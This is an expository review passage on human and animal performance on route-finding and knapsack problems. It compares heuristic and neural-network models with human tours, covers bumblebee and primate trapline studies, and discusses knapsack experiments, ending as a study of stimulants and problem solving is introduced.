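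Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues (2006), in *It looks easy! Heuristics for combinatorial optimization problems*, then tested boundary following more directly by comparing people who were free to follow the boundary with people whom the task prevented from doing so. The first group drew tours significantly closer to the optimum, and two further experiments confirmed this on larger maps. A rule based only on the nearest points would not predict this difference, so people probably use the overall shape of the map. However, boundary following could help people when it is available without being the strategy they normally use.

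Paths that do not return to the start offer another test. MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod (2006), in *A Comparison of Heuristic and Human Performance on Open Versions*, compared human paths with those of three heuristics, based on the convex hull, the nearest neighbour and crossing avoidance. The convex hull heuristic fitted the human paths best overall when they compared length, overlap and number of crossings. Sengupta, Mariescu-Istodor and Fränti (2018), in *Planning Your Route*, point out that all three heuristics produced worse paths than people did, and they doubt that people construct convex hulls in their heads. They find it more plausible that people go to the nearest point but use some extra intelligence to avoid crossings and dead ends.

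### The test on tsp150k

Yan and colleagues had far more data to test such rules. On 50,000 of their maps, they compared the tours produced by several methods with all the human tours for the same map. They used five similarity measures, including the share of links two tours have in common and how closely the order of their cities agrees. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five into an aggregate score. For comparison, they scored one randomly drawn human tour per map.

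| Tour | Shared links | Agreement in order (−1 to 1) | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 43.6% | 0.266 | 0.447 |
| Convex hull, cheapest insertion | 57.1% | 0.130 | 0.449 |
| Convex hull, largest interior angle | 56.1% | 0.129 | 0.445 |
| Random human tour | 50.3% | 0.333 | 0.547 |
| Shortest tour | 58.0% | 0.331 | 0.592 |

All three classical heuristics have lower aggregate scores than the random human tour. Yan and colleagues conclude that these heuristics capture too little of the systematic structure in human tours. A random human tour is a modest standard, because it contains one person's mistakes, which other people do not share. Such mistakes are also why the shortest tour can resemble human tours more than human tours resemble each other.

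The conclusion is convincing for nearest neighbour, which does worse than the random human tour on all five measures. It is less convincing for the two hull heuristics, which share more links with human tours than a random human tour does, and almost as many as the shortest tour does. Their low aggregate scores come from the measures that depend on the order of the cities.

The choice of starting city may explain much of this. The tours A-B-C-D-E-F and D-E-F-A-B-C are the same round trip, but they don't match at any position when their orders are compared. All the human tours began at a marked city. Yan and colleagues describe nearest neighbour as starting there too, but they mention no starting city for the hull heuristics. If the hull tours began elsewhere, their order scores would be low even where the routes were identical. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why they share so many links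 with human tours but agree so little in order.

The test also used the ordinary insertion heuristics, not the sequential model that MacGregor and colleagues proposed for people. It is therefore strong evidence against nearest neighbour as an account of human tours, but it doesn't show whether people build their tours around the hull. A fairer test would run the sequential model on the same maps, starting from the marked city.

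Most human tours follow the hull, and most avoid crossings, but both principles have exceptions. Yan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate human tours, and its tours sometimes crossed themselves and broke hull order, which the shortest tours never do. Some of these faults may come from the network rather than from people, but the older experiments found crossings in about 6% of tours that people drew.

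Removing the crossings from human tours would not bring them much closer to the optimum, because only 6% have any. The other 94% already visit the hull points in the right order, so any excess length in them must come from the interior points, which people fit into the wrong gaps or visit in the wrong order.

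## Clustering and learned search as models of human tours

People who follow the hull and avoid crossings still have to decide where the interior points go in the tour. One proposal is that they see the points as groups, choose an order for the groups, and then find a route through each group.

### What clustering saves and what it misses

If 24 cities form six clusters of four, there are 5!/2 = 60 round trips through the clusters and 4! = 24 orders for visiting the cities within each cluster. Someone who treats these parts separately has 60 + 6 × 24 = 204 possibilities to compare, while the whole map has about 1.29 × 10²² tours.

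Requiring a person to finish each cluster before leaving it would still allow 60 × 24⁶ tours, or about 11 billion. To get down to 204, the person also has to choose the route through each cluster without considering the others. This can lead to mistakes, because the best route through a cluster depends on where the tour enters and leaves it.

Even the rule of finishing each cluster before leaving it can exclude the shortest tour. For example, suppose there are three pairs of points, at (0, 0) and (0, 2), (5, 0) and (5, 2), and (10, 0) and (10, 2). The shortest tour is the rectangle around them, which has length 24. It visits the lower point of the middle pair on the way out and the upper one on the way back, so it leaves that cluster before finishing it. The shortest tour that keeps every pair together has length 26.2, which is 9% longer.

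This longer tour crosses itself between the two middle points, and removing the crossing produces the rectangle. People rarely draw crossings, so most would probably draw the rectangle even if they saw the three pairs clearly. Clustering is therefore unlikely to be the only thing that guides them.

### The pyramid model

Graham et al. proposed the best-known model of this kind, inspired by the way human vision seems to process a scene at several levels of detail. Kong and Schunn (2007), in *Global vs. local information processing in visual/spatial problem solving*, describe its steps:

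1. Blur the map to several degrees and stack the copies in layers, with the original at the bottom and the most blurred copy at the top.
2. Find the peaks in each layer, where nearby points have merged into a blob. The top layer has three peaks, and only one tour connects three points.
3. Go down one layer and insert its peaks into the tour, strongest first, each where it adds the least length.
4. Repeat until the tour reaches the bottom layer, where every peak is a single city.

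The model sets the overall shape of the route while there are only a few blobs to connect, then makes a local change at each later step, without ever comparing whole tours.

Pizlo and colleagues later built a version that imitates human vision, which is sharp only near the point of gaze. The program blurs the map, cuts it in two along the emptiest vertical or horizontal line, and keeps dividing the resulting clusters until each contains one city. It then starts at a random city with a rough tour through the centres of the largest clusters. Near the current city, it replaces each centre with the centres of the smaller clusters inside it until it reaches single cities, leaving the rest of the map coarse until it gets there. A parameter, k, limits how far along the tour from the current city the program looks for a place to insert each new centre or city.

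The pyramid model starts from clusters, but this procedure can split a cluster between two parts of the tour. Suppose it starts in the middle pair of the earlier example, while the outer pairs are still single blobs at (0, 1) and (10, 1). It puts the first middle point on one of the two links between the blobs. Placing the second point next to the first would add 2 to the length, but placing it on the other link adds only 0.2. If k allows that choice, the program then finds the rectangle.

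Pizlo and colleagues tested the program on the 100 maps that their five subjects had solved. For each person and map, they chose the value of k, from 0 to 8, that gave the error closest to that person's. The average errors matched well, which is hardly surprising with nine settings to choose from on each map. The share of optimal tours also matched without further adjustment, but this was not an independent test, because an optimal tour is one with zero error. The results show that the program can produce tours about as good as these people's, but not that it produces the same tours.

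### K-means clusters and a sketched route

Kong and Schunn doubted that people could remember all the layers of a pyramid while drawing a tour. They had similar doubts about the convex hull model, which requires people to keep track of many planned links that are not yet on the screen. So they looked for a simpler sketch of the route that would fit in memory.

The first experiment tested how much people need an overview. Twenty-eight graduate students solved the same 20 maps of 10 to 100 points. Ten saw all the points throughout. Nine saw only one cluster at a time, after a preview during which they could take notes and choose a route through the cluster centres. The other nine saw one cluster at a time without a preview.

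The average gap was 5% for those who saw everything, 11% for those with a preview and 16% for those without one. Their thinking times, excluding the time needed for clicking, were 76, 54 and 42 seconds. An overview clearly helps, but the preview group could also choose the order of the clusters, so its advantage over the group without a preview may not come from remembering the map.

The difference between 5% and 11% is harder to reconcile with a strict clustering account. If people normally finished one cluster before thinking about the next, hiding the other clusters should have had little effect, but their gap roughly doubled. One possible explanation is that a program chose the clusters, and people might have grouped the points differently.

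The program used K-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that the squared distances from the points to the centre of their group add up to as little as possible. Kong and Schunn's model of human tours uses it too:

1. Sort the n points into about 2√n clusters, which is about ten for 24 points.
2. Find a short tour through the cluster centres and draw a smooth curve along it. If there are too many centres to try every order, apply the same method to the centres first.
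3. Match each point to the nearest place on the curve, and connect the points in the order of those places.

Once the curve exists, the model can discard the clusters. The table compares its tours with those of the people who saw all the points. The third column gives the difference between the model's average gap and people's, in percentage points. The fourth shows how well the model predicts which maps have large gaps, and the last shows how well it predicts which links people choose.

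| Model | Crossings over 20 maps | Difference in gap | Correlation of gaps | Correlation of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 110 | +17 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Convex hull, cheapest insertion | 6 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Convex hull, sequential | 2.3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Pyramid | 14 | +2 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| K-means | 2.8 | +4 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

People's tours had 2.3 crossings over the 20 maps. The K-means model has the highest correlations, but the sequential hull model of MacGregor and colleagues predicts links almost as well and matches the length of human tours better. On large maps, the K-means tours also zigzag, unlike human tours, because the model connects points on opposite sides of its curve.

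The correlations of links are less impressive than they look. Most pairs of points on a map are far apart, and neither people nor any sensible method would link them, so every method matches people's choices on most pairs. Even nearest neighbour reaches 0.83. The comparison also favours models whose tours vary from run to run, as people's do. This put the pyramid program at a disadvantage, because it always produced the same tour for a given map.

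Another result fits clustering less well. Ten of the maps came from a library of mostly real-world problems, which tend to have denser clusters than random maps. People who saw all the points did significantly worse on these ten than on the random maps, although their gap grew more slowly with size. Other experiments have found that clusters help, so the library maps may have been harder for some other reason.

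### Whether people's tours follow their own clusters

K-means may not group points as people do, so Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2022), in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, asked people to draw the clusters themselves. Sixty-seven undergraduates each circled the groups they saw on 40 maps of 10 to 30 points. Half of the maps had clustered points and half had dispersed ones. The students then did arithmetic for five minutes before drawing tours through the same maps, half of them now upside down.

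They then counted how often each tour passed from one of the person's clusters to another. If there are n points and c clusters, and the tour makes t such passages, the deviation is

(t − c) / (n − c).

A tour that finishes each cluster before leaving it makes c passages and has a deviation of zero. In the example with three pairs, the shortest tour makes four passages, so its deviation is (4 − 3)/(6 − 3), or one third.

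The deviation was zero in 52% of all trials and in 43% of those on the dispersed maps, which implies about 61% on the clustered maps. The summary of a 2025 talk, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, presents the 52% figure as support for a divide-and-conquer strategy.

Random tours almost never followed people's clusters exactly, but they are as weak a standard here as they are for length. The shortest tours, which Marupudi and colleagues found with Concorde, are a more informative comparison. They followed people's clusters about as well as people's own tours did, and more closely on dispersed maps. Concorde doesn't divide a map into clusters, so a good fit may only mean that short tours tend to connect nearby points before moving on. The same problem arose with the convex hull, which any tour without crossings has to follow.

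People's tours fitted the clusters they had circled themselves better than the clusters K-means produced, even though K-means used the same number of clusters. The circled clusters therefore contain information about the tours that the K-means clusters lack. But participants always drew the circles first, which may have encouraged them to follow the same groups in their tours.

Click times provide separate evidence. After allowing for the distance the mouse had to travel, people took at least 50 milliseconds longer to go to a new cluster than to another point in the same one. They may have been stopping to choose the next cluster, but the delay would also occur if they chose one point at a time and found the choice harder when no unvisited point was close by.

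Some of the mismatches may come from people seeing different groups the second time. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Clustering as a precursor to efficient and near-optimal solution of small instances*, 42 people clustered 56 sets of 15 to 40 points twice. Their groupings were generally reliable, though less so for dispersed points. In *The role of clustering in the efficient solution of small Traveling Salesperson Problems*, people's tours of the same maps were also reliable across two occasions. Marupudi and colleagues suggest that people may regroup the remaining points as they go, so they wouldn't have to remember the original clusters, but their tours could be longer.

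They also argue that finding the hull of n points takes on the order of n × log n steps in the worst case, while human times grow only in proportion to n. This isn't a strong reason to prefer clustering, because Dry and colleagues could not tell the two growth rates apart in human times. Pizlo and colleagues also estimate that even an efficient version of their pyramid program would usually need about n × log n steps.

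### A network that learns from good tours

All of these models follow rules that researchers wrote by hand. Yan and colleagues instead trained a pointer network, a neural network that takes in the positions of the cities and builds a tour by giving each unvisited city a probability of coming next. They trained it on 75,000 of their maps in four ways:

- on the shortest tours;
- by reinforcement learning alone, in which the network produces its own tours and receives a higher reward for shorter ones;
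- on the shortest tours, followed by reinforcement learning;
- on human tours.

A trained network can produce a tour in different ways. In Best-of-N, it draws N complete tours at random according to its probabilities and keeps the shortest. Beam search builds 100 partial tours at once, keeping those the network gives the highest probability. Yan and colleagues compared the resulting tours with human tours on 50,000 new maps, using the aggregate similarity score on which the classical heuristics had done badly.

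| Training | One random tour | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tours | 0.530 | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.582 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.561 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.563 |
| Shortest tours, then reinforcement learning | 0.565 | 0.593 | 0.600 | 0.576 |
| Human tours | 0.507 | 0.584 | 0.598 | 0.600 |

Among the models that had no access to human tours, the network trained on both the shortest tours and reinforcement learning came closest to people, with a score of 0.600 for the best of 100 tours. Yan and colleagues explain this by how widely each network spreads its probabilities. Training on the shortest tours gives a wide range of good tours, along with some poor ones. Reinforcement learning concentrates the probabilities on a few short tours, so drawing more tours adds little. Combining the two improves individual tours but keeps enough variety for repeated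 attempts to help.

The network trained on human tours also reached 0.600, which Yan and colleagues treat as an empirical upper limit. That limit applies only to this small network, and a better one could probably learn more from 20 million tours. A single random tour from the human-trained network scored 0.507, while a randomly chosen human tour scored 0.547, so the network did not imitate people very accurately.

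The shortest tours scored 0.592, only 0.008 less than the best network that never saw human data. With so many maps, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but retraining the network from another random start might change its score by as much. The shortest tours share slightly more links with human tours, 58.0% against 57.6%, but the network leads overall because of measures that depend on the order of the cities.

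Yan and colleagues found a clearer advantage when they compared eight geometric features, including crossings, smoothness and how much of the hull a tour follows. The shortest tours cannot reproduce the crossings people sometimes make. The network with both kinds of training matched the features best overall. But the comparison used tours from the network trained on human tours as its standard, not the human tours themselves. Because both networks have the same design, they may make some of the same mistakes, which would make their tours look alike even where people do something else.

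A similar score does not show that people work in a similar way. The elastic net, an older method, starts with a small ring in the middle of the map and stretches it towards the cities while keeping it as short as possible. It uses no training, clusters or repeated attempts, yet it scored 0.593. Concorde, which rules out alternatives, produced the tours that scored 0.592. Three very different procedures thus scored within 0.008 of one another. Yan and colleagues did not test the pyramid or K-means models, which might have scored about as well.

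There are also practical reasons to doubt that people do what the network does. Drawing 100 complete tours through 24 cities takes more than 2,000 choices, but the WeChat players finished such maps in under nine seconds on average. The players also got no feedback on tour length, and few people have seen thousands of optimal tours. Yan and colleagues suggest that people may learn what good tours look like from simpler everyday problems, where the best solution is easier to find.

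They also argue that the players' long pause before the first choice is consistent with comparing several tours mentally before starting. But players would also pause there if they began by grouping the points or looking for the outline of the map.

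## Route finding by animals and young children

People who draw tours see every city at once, and most models of how they do it depend on that overview. A bee looking for nectar has to discover the flowers one by one, remember where they are and fly between them, yet it often ends up with a fairly short route. Animals whose food replenishes, such as bees, hummingbirds and bats, often visit the same places in the same order repeatedly. Biologists call such a route a trapline, after the round a hunter makes to check traps.

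### Rules for choosing the next site

An animal that follows the nearest-neighbour rule considers only its next move, while one that looks further ahead adds up the distances of several moves before making the first.

For example, suppose a monkey stands on a straight path with food 1 m and 5 m to its right and 2 m to its left, and does not have to return to its starting point. If it always goes to the nearest food, it walks 1 m right, 3 m left and 7 m right, or 11 m in total. Looking two moves ahead doesn't help, because the shortest pair of moves also begins with the food 1 m away. The monkey has to look three moves ahead to find the shortest route, which starts to the left and takes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 m. With three sites, looking three moves ahead means comparing all six possible orders.

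Animals also save distance by not returning to sites they have just emptied. *Mild movement sequence repetition in five primate species* (Kumpan, Vining and colleagues, 2022) simulated animals that moved at random between feeding sites. The simulation had to bar animals from going straight back to the site they had just left, because otherwise some got stuck going back and forth between two sites.

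### How bees learn a route

Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012), in *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*, placed five artificial flowers at the corners of a pentagon with 50 m sides, too far apart for a bee to see one from another. Each flower held a fifth of the sugar water a bee could carry, so the bee had to visit all five to fill up. They tested seven bumblebees, one per day, and each made about 29 trips from the nest.

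The nest and the five flowers make six sites, which allow 5!/2 = 60 different loops. Each of the seven bees flew the shortest loop, which is 312 m long, more often than any other complete route. They first flew it after about 18 bouts on average and used it in 27% of all bouts. One inexperienced bee covered 1,953 m on its first flight, while the five experienced bees tracked by radar averaged 458 m on their last. This was still 47% more than the shortest loop, partly because bees do not fly in straight lines.

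The bees weren't simply following the nearest-neighbour rule, because in 52% of the bouts that took in all five flowers they moved at least once between flowers that were not neighbours. Nor did they keep to the order in which they had discovered the flowers. Lihoreau's team proposed that a bee keeps a route when it proves shorter than the best so far:

1. Give every link between two sites a probability, higher for sites that are close together.
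2. Fly from site to site according to these probabilities.
3. Back at the nest, add up the straight-line lengths of the links flown.
4. If the trip took in every flower and was shorter than any earlier complete trip, remember its length and multiply the probabilities of its links by a fixed factor, which was 2 in the simulations.
5. Use the new probabilities on the next trip.

Simulated bees that followed this rule matched the real ones on all six measures the researchers compared, including the number of bouts before the best loop first appeared. However, the researchers had designed the rule after studying the same seven bees, so a good match was to be expected.

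### Finding the best of 60 loops by repetition

A simpler calculation shows how much repetition can do on six sites. Suppose the nest and five flowers are the corners of a regular hexagon, so that the shortest loop runs around the edge. A bee that visits the flowers in random order, without revisits, flies this loop in one bout out of 60 on average. The chance that it has done so at least once after k bouts is

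1 − (59/60)ᵏ.

Now suppose that each unvisited neighbouring flower is twice as likely to be next as each unvisited flower further away. The chance of flying around the edge in a single bout is then 4/7 × 2/5 × 2/4 × 2/3, or 7.6%.

| Bouts | Random order | Neighbours twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 15% | 55% |
| 18 | 26% | 76% |
| 30 | 40% | 91% |
| 60 | 64% | 99% |

The real bees took about eight bouts to discover all the flowers and flew the best loop about ten bouts later. A mild preference for nearby flowers could explain much of that speed without any learning about routes. Memory is still needed to explain why the bees came back to the best loop.

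The same rule works much less well with more flowers. Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka (2013), in *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees*, simulated it on random layouts and found it effective for up to about ten flowers. With 20 flowers, swapping two of them would still have shortened 98.5% of the best routes the simulated bees found in 65 bouts, roughly a day's foraging. A second day only reduced this to 96.5%.

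Reynolds and colleagues also compared the rule with several earlier experiments. It fitted the field data only if the factor in step 4 was between about 1.5 and 4, and the indoor data only if the factor was smaller. They interpret the factor as the bee's motivation to shorten its route, which would be greater where detours add hundreds of metres. This is plausible, but the good fit is less impressive if the factor has to change with the setting.

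### Layouts where the nearest flower is a poor choice

In the pentagon, a bee can fly the shortest loop by always moving to a neighbouring flower, so that experiment could not show whether bees care about the length of the whole route or only about the next step. *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes* (Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues, 2011) had already tested this with six flowers in an indoor flight room, arranged so that the nearest-neighbour route was 37% longer than the shortest. Eight bees made 80 bouts each, and flew the shortest route in 21% of bouts and the nearest-neighbour route in only 0.3%.

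Six of the eight bees flew the shortest route more often than any other, and it was the second most common route for the other two. But the bees kept returning to empty flowers and trying other orders, so their flights in the last ten bouts were still 56% longer than the shortest route.

This is good evidence that bees don't only follow the nearest-neighbour rule. It is weaker evidence that they compare the lengths of whole routes, because the shortest route ran around the edge of the layout and most of the bees tended to keep circling in the same direction. A bee with that habit would often find the shortest route without any sense of total distance.

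*Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees* (Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues, 2017) reports a field experiment with the opposite result. The shortest loop around its five feeders was about as long as in the pentagon, but some feeders were close together, so a bee that made short hops flew a long route. Of the six bees tracked, two never found all the feeders and only one ever flew the shortest loop, on 15 of its 47 bouts. Over half of all moves were to the nearest site.

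The four bees that found every feeder still shortened their flights over the first day, from an average of 1,016 m in the first five bouts to 539 m in the last five. They did this mostly by making fewer excursions beyond the feeders, and partly by flying straighter. A straight-line route in the order they visited the feeders would have been 418 m at the start and 429 m at the end, while the shortest loop was 300 m. This comparison hides some improvement because early flights often left out the farthest feeder, but the bees clearly did not find a near-optimal order.

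This is hard to reconcile with the indoor experiment, where bees rarely flew the nearest-neighbour route. One possible reason is that bees in the flight room could see all the flowers, which may have made circling them easier. The experiments used six and eight bees, so individual habits could also account for part of the difference.

Results with ten flowers were mixed too. Reynolds and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment with three indoor layouts. Three of six bees settled on the shortest route in the first layout, one of five in the second and none of five in the third. In the third layout, moving to the nearest flower required sharp turns and led away from the shortest route. The bee rule also failed in all 100 simulations of that layout.

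### Monkeys and lemurs

Claims about planning in monkeys rest largely on studies of vervets. In 1997 Cramer and Gallistel reported that captive vervets took the shortest route among six food sites and seemed to plan three steps ahead. Their study included only four monkeys and 26 trials. Charles Janson later suggested that the monkeys may have been avoiding the experimenters, who stood near the food.

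In *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics*, Teichroeb (2015) tested wild vervets in Uganda on six platforms, each baited with a slice of banana. The study adapted its layout from the indoor bee experiment, but the monkeys did not have to return to their starting point. Monkeys on their own took the shortest path in 40% of 276 complete trials. Two adult males accounted for 254 of these trials, so the figure is weak evidence about vervets in general.

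Across all trials, the monkeys' paths averaged about 10% longer than the shortest path. The paper gives the averages for individual monkeys as 1.04 to 1.28%, but its distances in metres show that these are ratios, so the paths were 4 to 28% longer than the shortest.

The shortest path nearly always matched the one the convex hull heuristic would produce. Teichroeb favours the heuristic as the explanation, partly because the five monkeys that found the shortest path did so after about two attempts on average and did not improve with further practice. Quick success counts against slow trial and error, but an animal that could see all six platforms and plan its path would also succeed quickly.

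In *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route*, Teichroeb and Smeltzer (2018) therefore arranged six platforms in a Z shape, where the rules usually lead to different paths. Across 615 trials, 17 monkeys followed the nearest-neighbour rule in 55%, took the shortest path in 26% and followed the convex hull in fewer than 2%. The vervets' apparent use of the hull in the earlier experiment may have depended on that experiment's layout.

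The researchers also argue that vervets plan ahead when simple rules lead to long detours, but at least part of the pattern may have another explanation. In their data, when monkeys started from either end of the Z, the nearest-neighbour path was 4.6 m longer than the shortest path, and they chose it 94 times and the shortest path 90 times. When they started from the platforms next to the ends, the detour was almost the same, 4.4 m, but they chose the nearest-neighbour path 211 times and the shortest path only 63 times. The nearest-neighbour path from those platforms began along a straight row, so the monkeys may simply have liked to go straight ahead.

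Kumpan and colleagues combined 852 trials by 40 animals of five species and compared them with simulated animals that learned by a version of the bee rule. Vervets and Japanese macaques took fairly short paths from the start and did not improve, which suggests they used rules they already had. Two species of lemur and the aye-aye, a related primate, improved with practice, as the bee rule predicts. But all the monkeys were wild or free-ranging and all the lemurs and aye-ayes were captive, so living conditions may explain some of the difference.

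### Pigeons and young children

*Performance of Young Children on "Traveling Salesperson" Navigation Tasks* (Miyata, Watanabe and Minagawa, 2014) adapted a task that Miyata and Fujita had designed for pigeons. The pigeons pecked at a screen to move a square to two or three goals. They often went to the nearest goal first, and when two goals lay close together they tended to visit that pair before the isolated one.

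In the children's version, 29 children aged three to five and 12 adults touched arrows to lead a hungry dog to two or three bones. The dog could move only horizontally or vertically and did not have to return. The table gives the share of trials in which participants visited the bones in an optimal order.

| Layout | Younger children | Older children | Adults | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bones, one nearer | 71% | 83% | 100% | 50% |
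| Narrow diamond, three bones | 57% | 83% | 96% | 33% |
| Wider diamond, three bones | 32% | 50% | 75% | 33% |

The younger children did no better than guessing on the wider diamond, although the wrong order added only one move. With two bones, they made 14.1 moves on average when 10 were enough. They went to the farther bone first in 29% of trials, which added two moves each time, so their choice of order explains only about 0.6 of the 4.1 extra moves. The rest came from moving the dog inefficiently between the bones.

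Miyata and colleagues told the children to be quick, not to find the shortest route, and they point out that the youngest may not have understood that fewer moves would save time. The bees also had dozens of attempts at a single layout. The results therefore don't show that three-year-olds are worse route finders than bees.

### Six sites are too few to rank brains

Meadows (2012), in *Understanding the Flight of the Bumblebee*, contrasts bees with computers on the mistaken assumption that computers must compare all possible routes to solve the TSP. Exact solvers do not work that way, and a computer could compare all 60 loops through Woodgate's five feeders almost instantly anyway. The bees do not solve the TSP in general, which would require a method that works for any number of sites in any arrangement. Most of them failed to find the shortest loop through the five feeders.

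Animals also have good reasons not to take the shortest route, so a longer one is not always a mistake. *Trade-off between travel distance and prioritization of high-reward sites in traplining bumblebees* (Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues, 2011) found that bees went to an especially rich flower first if this made the route 18% longer, but not if it made it 42% longer. In Teichroeb's experiment, dominant monkeys with competitors nearby often headed for a cluster of platforms, where they could secure several slices of banana.

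But even where animals do find the shortest route, a small layout limits how much worse other routes can be. On the hexagon, a loop that visits the sites in random order is on average only 49% longer than the shortest, compared with about 170% longer for 20 randomly placed cities. If a bumblebee can find the shortest route between six sites with enough practice, a person doing the same is no evidence that they are close to any limit of intelligence.

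Similar percentages can also hide large differences in ability. The vervets' paths through six platforms were about 10% longer than the shortest, and people's quick tours of 24 cities are 11% longer, but this doesn't make monkeys and people about equally good at finding routes. People can draw a decent tour through 120 points at the first attempt, while the bee rule still produces routes that could easily be improved after 65 flights among 20 flowers. People's advantage over bees is mainly that they can handle more sites and need fewer attempts. A system more capable than people could have the same kind of advantage without doing visibly better on small maps.

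## Human accuracy on knapsack and satisfiability problems

Many NP-hard problems have no helpful picture like the map of cities in the travelling salesman problem. In the 0-1 knapsack problem, every item has a weight and a value, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. "0-1" means that a person must either leave an item out (0) or pack it whole (1). Ten items allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets, and twelve allow 4,096.

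### Twenty people and eight knapsacks

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems of 10 or 12 items. Participants had two attempts at each problem and up to four minutes per attempt. They clicked on items to add or remove them, while the screen showed the total weight and value. Each attempt paid up to $4, depending on the value of the set submitted.

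Participants found the best set of items in 37.4% of attempts, with success rates ranging from 2.7% on the hardest knapsack to 74.4% on the easiest. Yet the sets they submitted were worth 97.4% of the optimum on average, and the lowest average for any knapsack was 95.8%.

This was better than trial and error. Participants tried about 14 different sets per attempt, and Murawski and Bossaerts calculate that the same number of random tries would have found the best set only about 10% of the time. A random try here means adding items at random until nothing else fits. Such a knapsack is worth 85.3% of the optimum on average, which gives people a normalised score of

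(97.4 − 85.3) / (100 − 85.3) = 82%.

The 2.6% shortfall is smaller than the 6.2% excess on 10-city maps in the WeChat game, but it is easier to get close to the optimum in a knapsack problem. A random tour through 10 cities is about 80% longer than the shortest, so the WeChat players closed about 92% of the gap between random and optimal, in 3.5 seconds. The knapsack participants closed 82% in almost three minutes. The baselines aren't equivalent, since a randomly filled knapsack is at least full, but the comparison gives no reason to think that people are better at knapsacks than at tours.

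### How a set can be nearly the best and still wrong

Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with a weight limit of 265 and these ten items:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The best set is B, E and H, which weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375. The set A, C, D, F and H also weighs exactly 265 and is worth 372. Of the 1,024 possible sets, only the best one is worth more without being too heavy. To reach it from the second set, a person would have to replace A, C, D and F with B and E, and every smaller change makes the knapsack less valuable or too heavy.

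Someone who submits the second set gets 99.2% of the maximum value, but the attempt counts as a failure. Murawski and Bossaerts' data therefore support the claims that people get close to the maximum value and that they usually don't find the best set.

### Sahni-k

The greedy rule for knapsacks packs items from highest to lowest value per unit of weight and skips any that no longer fit. Sahni-k is the smallest number of items that someone must choose by trial before the greedy rule completes the best knapsack.

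Suppose item X weighs 6 kg and is worth 12, Y weighs 5 kg and is worth 9, and Z weighs 5 kg and is worth 8. The greedy order is X, Y, Z. If the limit is 11 kg, the rule packs X and Y, worth 21. This is the best set, so k = 0.

If the limit is 10 kg, the greedy rule selects X, which leaves no room for anything else, and the total value is 12. The best set is now Y and Z, worth 17. A solver can find it by trying each item as the first choice and filling the remaining space with the greedy rule. Starting with Y leaves too little room for X, so the rule adds Z. Only one item has to be chosen by trial, so k = 1.

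The ten-item knapsack above has k = 3:

| Items chosen by trial | Starting sets | Best value found | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 322 | 86% |
| 1 | 10 | 367 | 98% |
| 2 | 45 | 372 | 99% |
| 3 | 120 | 375 | 100% |

The plain greedy rule does badly here because it leaves 42 units of weight unused, one too few to fit item I. But trying ten starting items brings the value to 98% of the optimum, about what people achieved on average. This is a single example, but it shows that reaching a high percentage of the optimal value does not require much search.

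People found the optimal solution less often as k rose. Bossaerts and colleagues report success rates of about 77% for k = 0 and 7% for k = 4, although the first figure is slightly above the highest rate in the original paper. An earlier study of 124 people with the same eight knapsacks found the same relationship. However, only one of the eight had k = 0 and only one had k = 4. In the k = 4 knapsack, values and weights were perfectly correlated, which according to Murawski and Bossaerts makes it impossible to rank the items by value per unit of weight. People may have failed on it for that reason rather than because of its high k, but eight knapsacks are too few to tell.

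The participants' moves suggest that they started with something like the greedy rule. They tended to add the items with the most value per unit of weight first, then looked for improvements by swapping. On knapsacks with a high k, people who swapped several items at once did better. Participants rarely removed a wrong item that they had added early, and those whose first full knapsack was far from the best set tended to end up far from it too.

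Each participant looked at 3.6% of the possible sets on average, but all 20 together covered 42.1%. For every knapsack, at least one of them found the best set quickly. Matching the best of the 20 on each knapsack would therefore be a good deal better than typical human performance.

### Searching after the gains have stopped

On average, participants stopped making progress early in an attempt and then spent most of their time on changes that gained nothing. Murawski and Bossaerts think this violates the economic principle that people stop once further effort no longer benefits them. But the participants did not know the value of the best set, so they could not tell that they had nothing left to gain. The stakes were also low, since the missing 2.6% was worth about ten cents if pay was strictly proportional to value.

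People who found the optimum may not have realised they had. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second. This is only indirect evidence, because some may have known their answer was optimal and later forgotten it.

Oddly, people in the study came closer to the optimal value on the knapsacks that fewer of them solved. The correlation between difficulty and average value was 0.84. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people worked harder on difficult knapsacks, but acknowledge that it is unclear how people could have recognised them, since calculating Sahni-k, the measure of difficulty, requires knowing the solution.

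A simpler explanation is that some knapsacks have many sets of items that are almost as good as the best one, which makes it easy to come close to the optimum but hard to find it. For example, if every item has the same value per unit of weight, any set that nearly fills the knapsack is nearly optimal. The correlation is also based on only eight averages, all between 95.8% and 99.0%.

### More effort and more money

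Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used the same eight knapsacks to test whether stimulants improve problem solving. Forty people attended four sessions at least a week apart. Before each session they took a placebo or one of three prescription drugs that some students and employees use to work better: methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil.

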